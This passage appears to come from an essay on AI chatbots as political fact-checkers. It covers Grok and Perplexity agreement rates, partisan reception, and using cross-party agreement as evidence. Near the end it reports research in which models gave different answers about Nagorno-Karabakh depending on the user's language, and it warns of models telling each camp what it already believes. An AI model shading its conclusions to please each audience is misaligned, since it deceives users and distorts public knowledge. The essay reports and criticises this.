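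So a model does not have to produce equal totals for the two parties. As with Community Notes, the gap between the parties is weaker evidence of who posts more falsehoods, because users chose which posts to check. The bots may also share errors, for instance by relying on the same news sources.

The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On the remaining third or so, they disagreed more mildly.

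The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The humans agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so many of these claims were hard for anyone to classify. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X, and they agreed with the humans not significantly less often than the humans agreed with one another. These figures describe models from 2025, and newer ones may perform differently.

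People can resist an accurate fact-check for partisan reasons. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew which bot had written a fact-check, their responses differed by party for Grok, though not for Perplexity. On X, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while the reverse was true of Perplexity.

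The split over Grok suggests that wording has a limited effect on whether people see an answer as legitimate, since the name attached to the answer also affects how they receive it. Training Grok to sound more balanced might do little to persuade people who distrust Grok itself, and could make its answers less clear for everyone else.

### Agreement as evidence

Cross-party agreement can still be useful evidence for a model, especially one that cannot check the facts itself. If agreement is a sign of accuracy, as the Community Notes designers believe, then it is good evidence for a claim, but a lack of agreement is very weak evidence against it.

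Suppose that 10% of accurate notes win agreement and 0.5% of inaccurate ones do, and that a model initially gives a note a 50% chance of being accurate. If the note wins agreement, the chance rises to

> 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.005) = 95%.

If it does not, the chance falls only to

> 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.995) = 47%.

The rates are invented, but any system that leaves most accurate notes undecided will show a similar pattern. A model should therefore raise its confidence in a claim when both camps accept it, and barely change that confidence when they don't. Requiring agreement before the model asserts a claim is a mistake, because the model would then withhold conclusions that other evidence supports whenever the camps disagree.

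### Facts, values and questions that mix them

Deference is easier to justify on questions of value, such as how much a society should spend to reduce a small risk of fraud, because no record can settle them the way a county record can settle whether ballots were blank. A widely used model that favored one answer could also influence many voters. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several models moved people's voting intentions toward Biden by up to two percentage points.

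Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. Equal approval from both parties can still be a useful target on some political questions, even if no answer is perfectly neutral.

On factual questions, a developer can use cross-party agreement to choose the wording. The developer first rejects any candidate answer that omits facts a reader needs, then chooses the remaining answer with the highest approval among supporters of whichever party likes it less. In the shredding example, this rules out the both-sides answer, and the developer chooses the sourced answer, which has an approval of 0.62. Without a sourced answer, the developer would choose the blunt one, at 0.30, and accept low approval from Party A's supporters because the only way to raise it would be to withhold what the record establishes.

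Many questions combine facts and values. A user might ask, "Can we trust the county to run the next election?" The model can say plainly that the shredded ballots were blank and describe any errors that auditors have found. How many errors are tolerable is partly a value judgment, so the model can present the main views without choosing one. Answering the two parts separately keeps the dispute over standards from making the facts about the shredded ballots look uncertain.

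Some words combine factual and moral claims that are harder to separate. Stray's example is whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, which involves disputed events, a legal definition and a moral judgment. He guesses that only 20% of each side might approve of even the best answer. A model could still report which events investigators have documented and how the legal definition works. A low approval score would not by itself mean that those parts were wrong.

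Experts are sometimes divided too. Koehler's panel of economists split almost evenly on the minimum wage, so a balanced presentation matched the evidence. A model should present the question as open because the economists disagree, whether or not the parties do.

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so it could cite different sources to different users. This is harmless if the conclusion stays the same. But Stray cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether the user asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. A model that adapts its conclusions this way could win high approval in every camp by telling people what they already believe.

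Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and the parties may dispute that decision too. A developer could publish its standard in advance, such as treating certified vote counts and public disposal records as settled unless someone produces specific evidence against them. Party A's supporters might still reject the answer about the truck, but they could check whether the model applies the same standard to rumors about their opponents.
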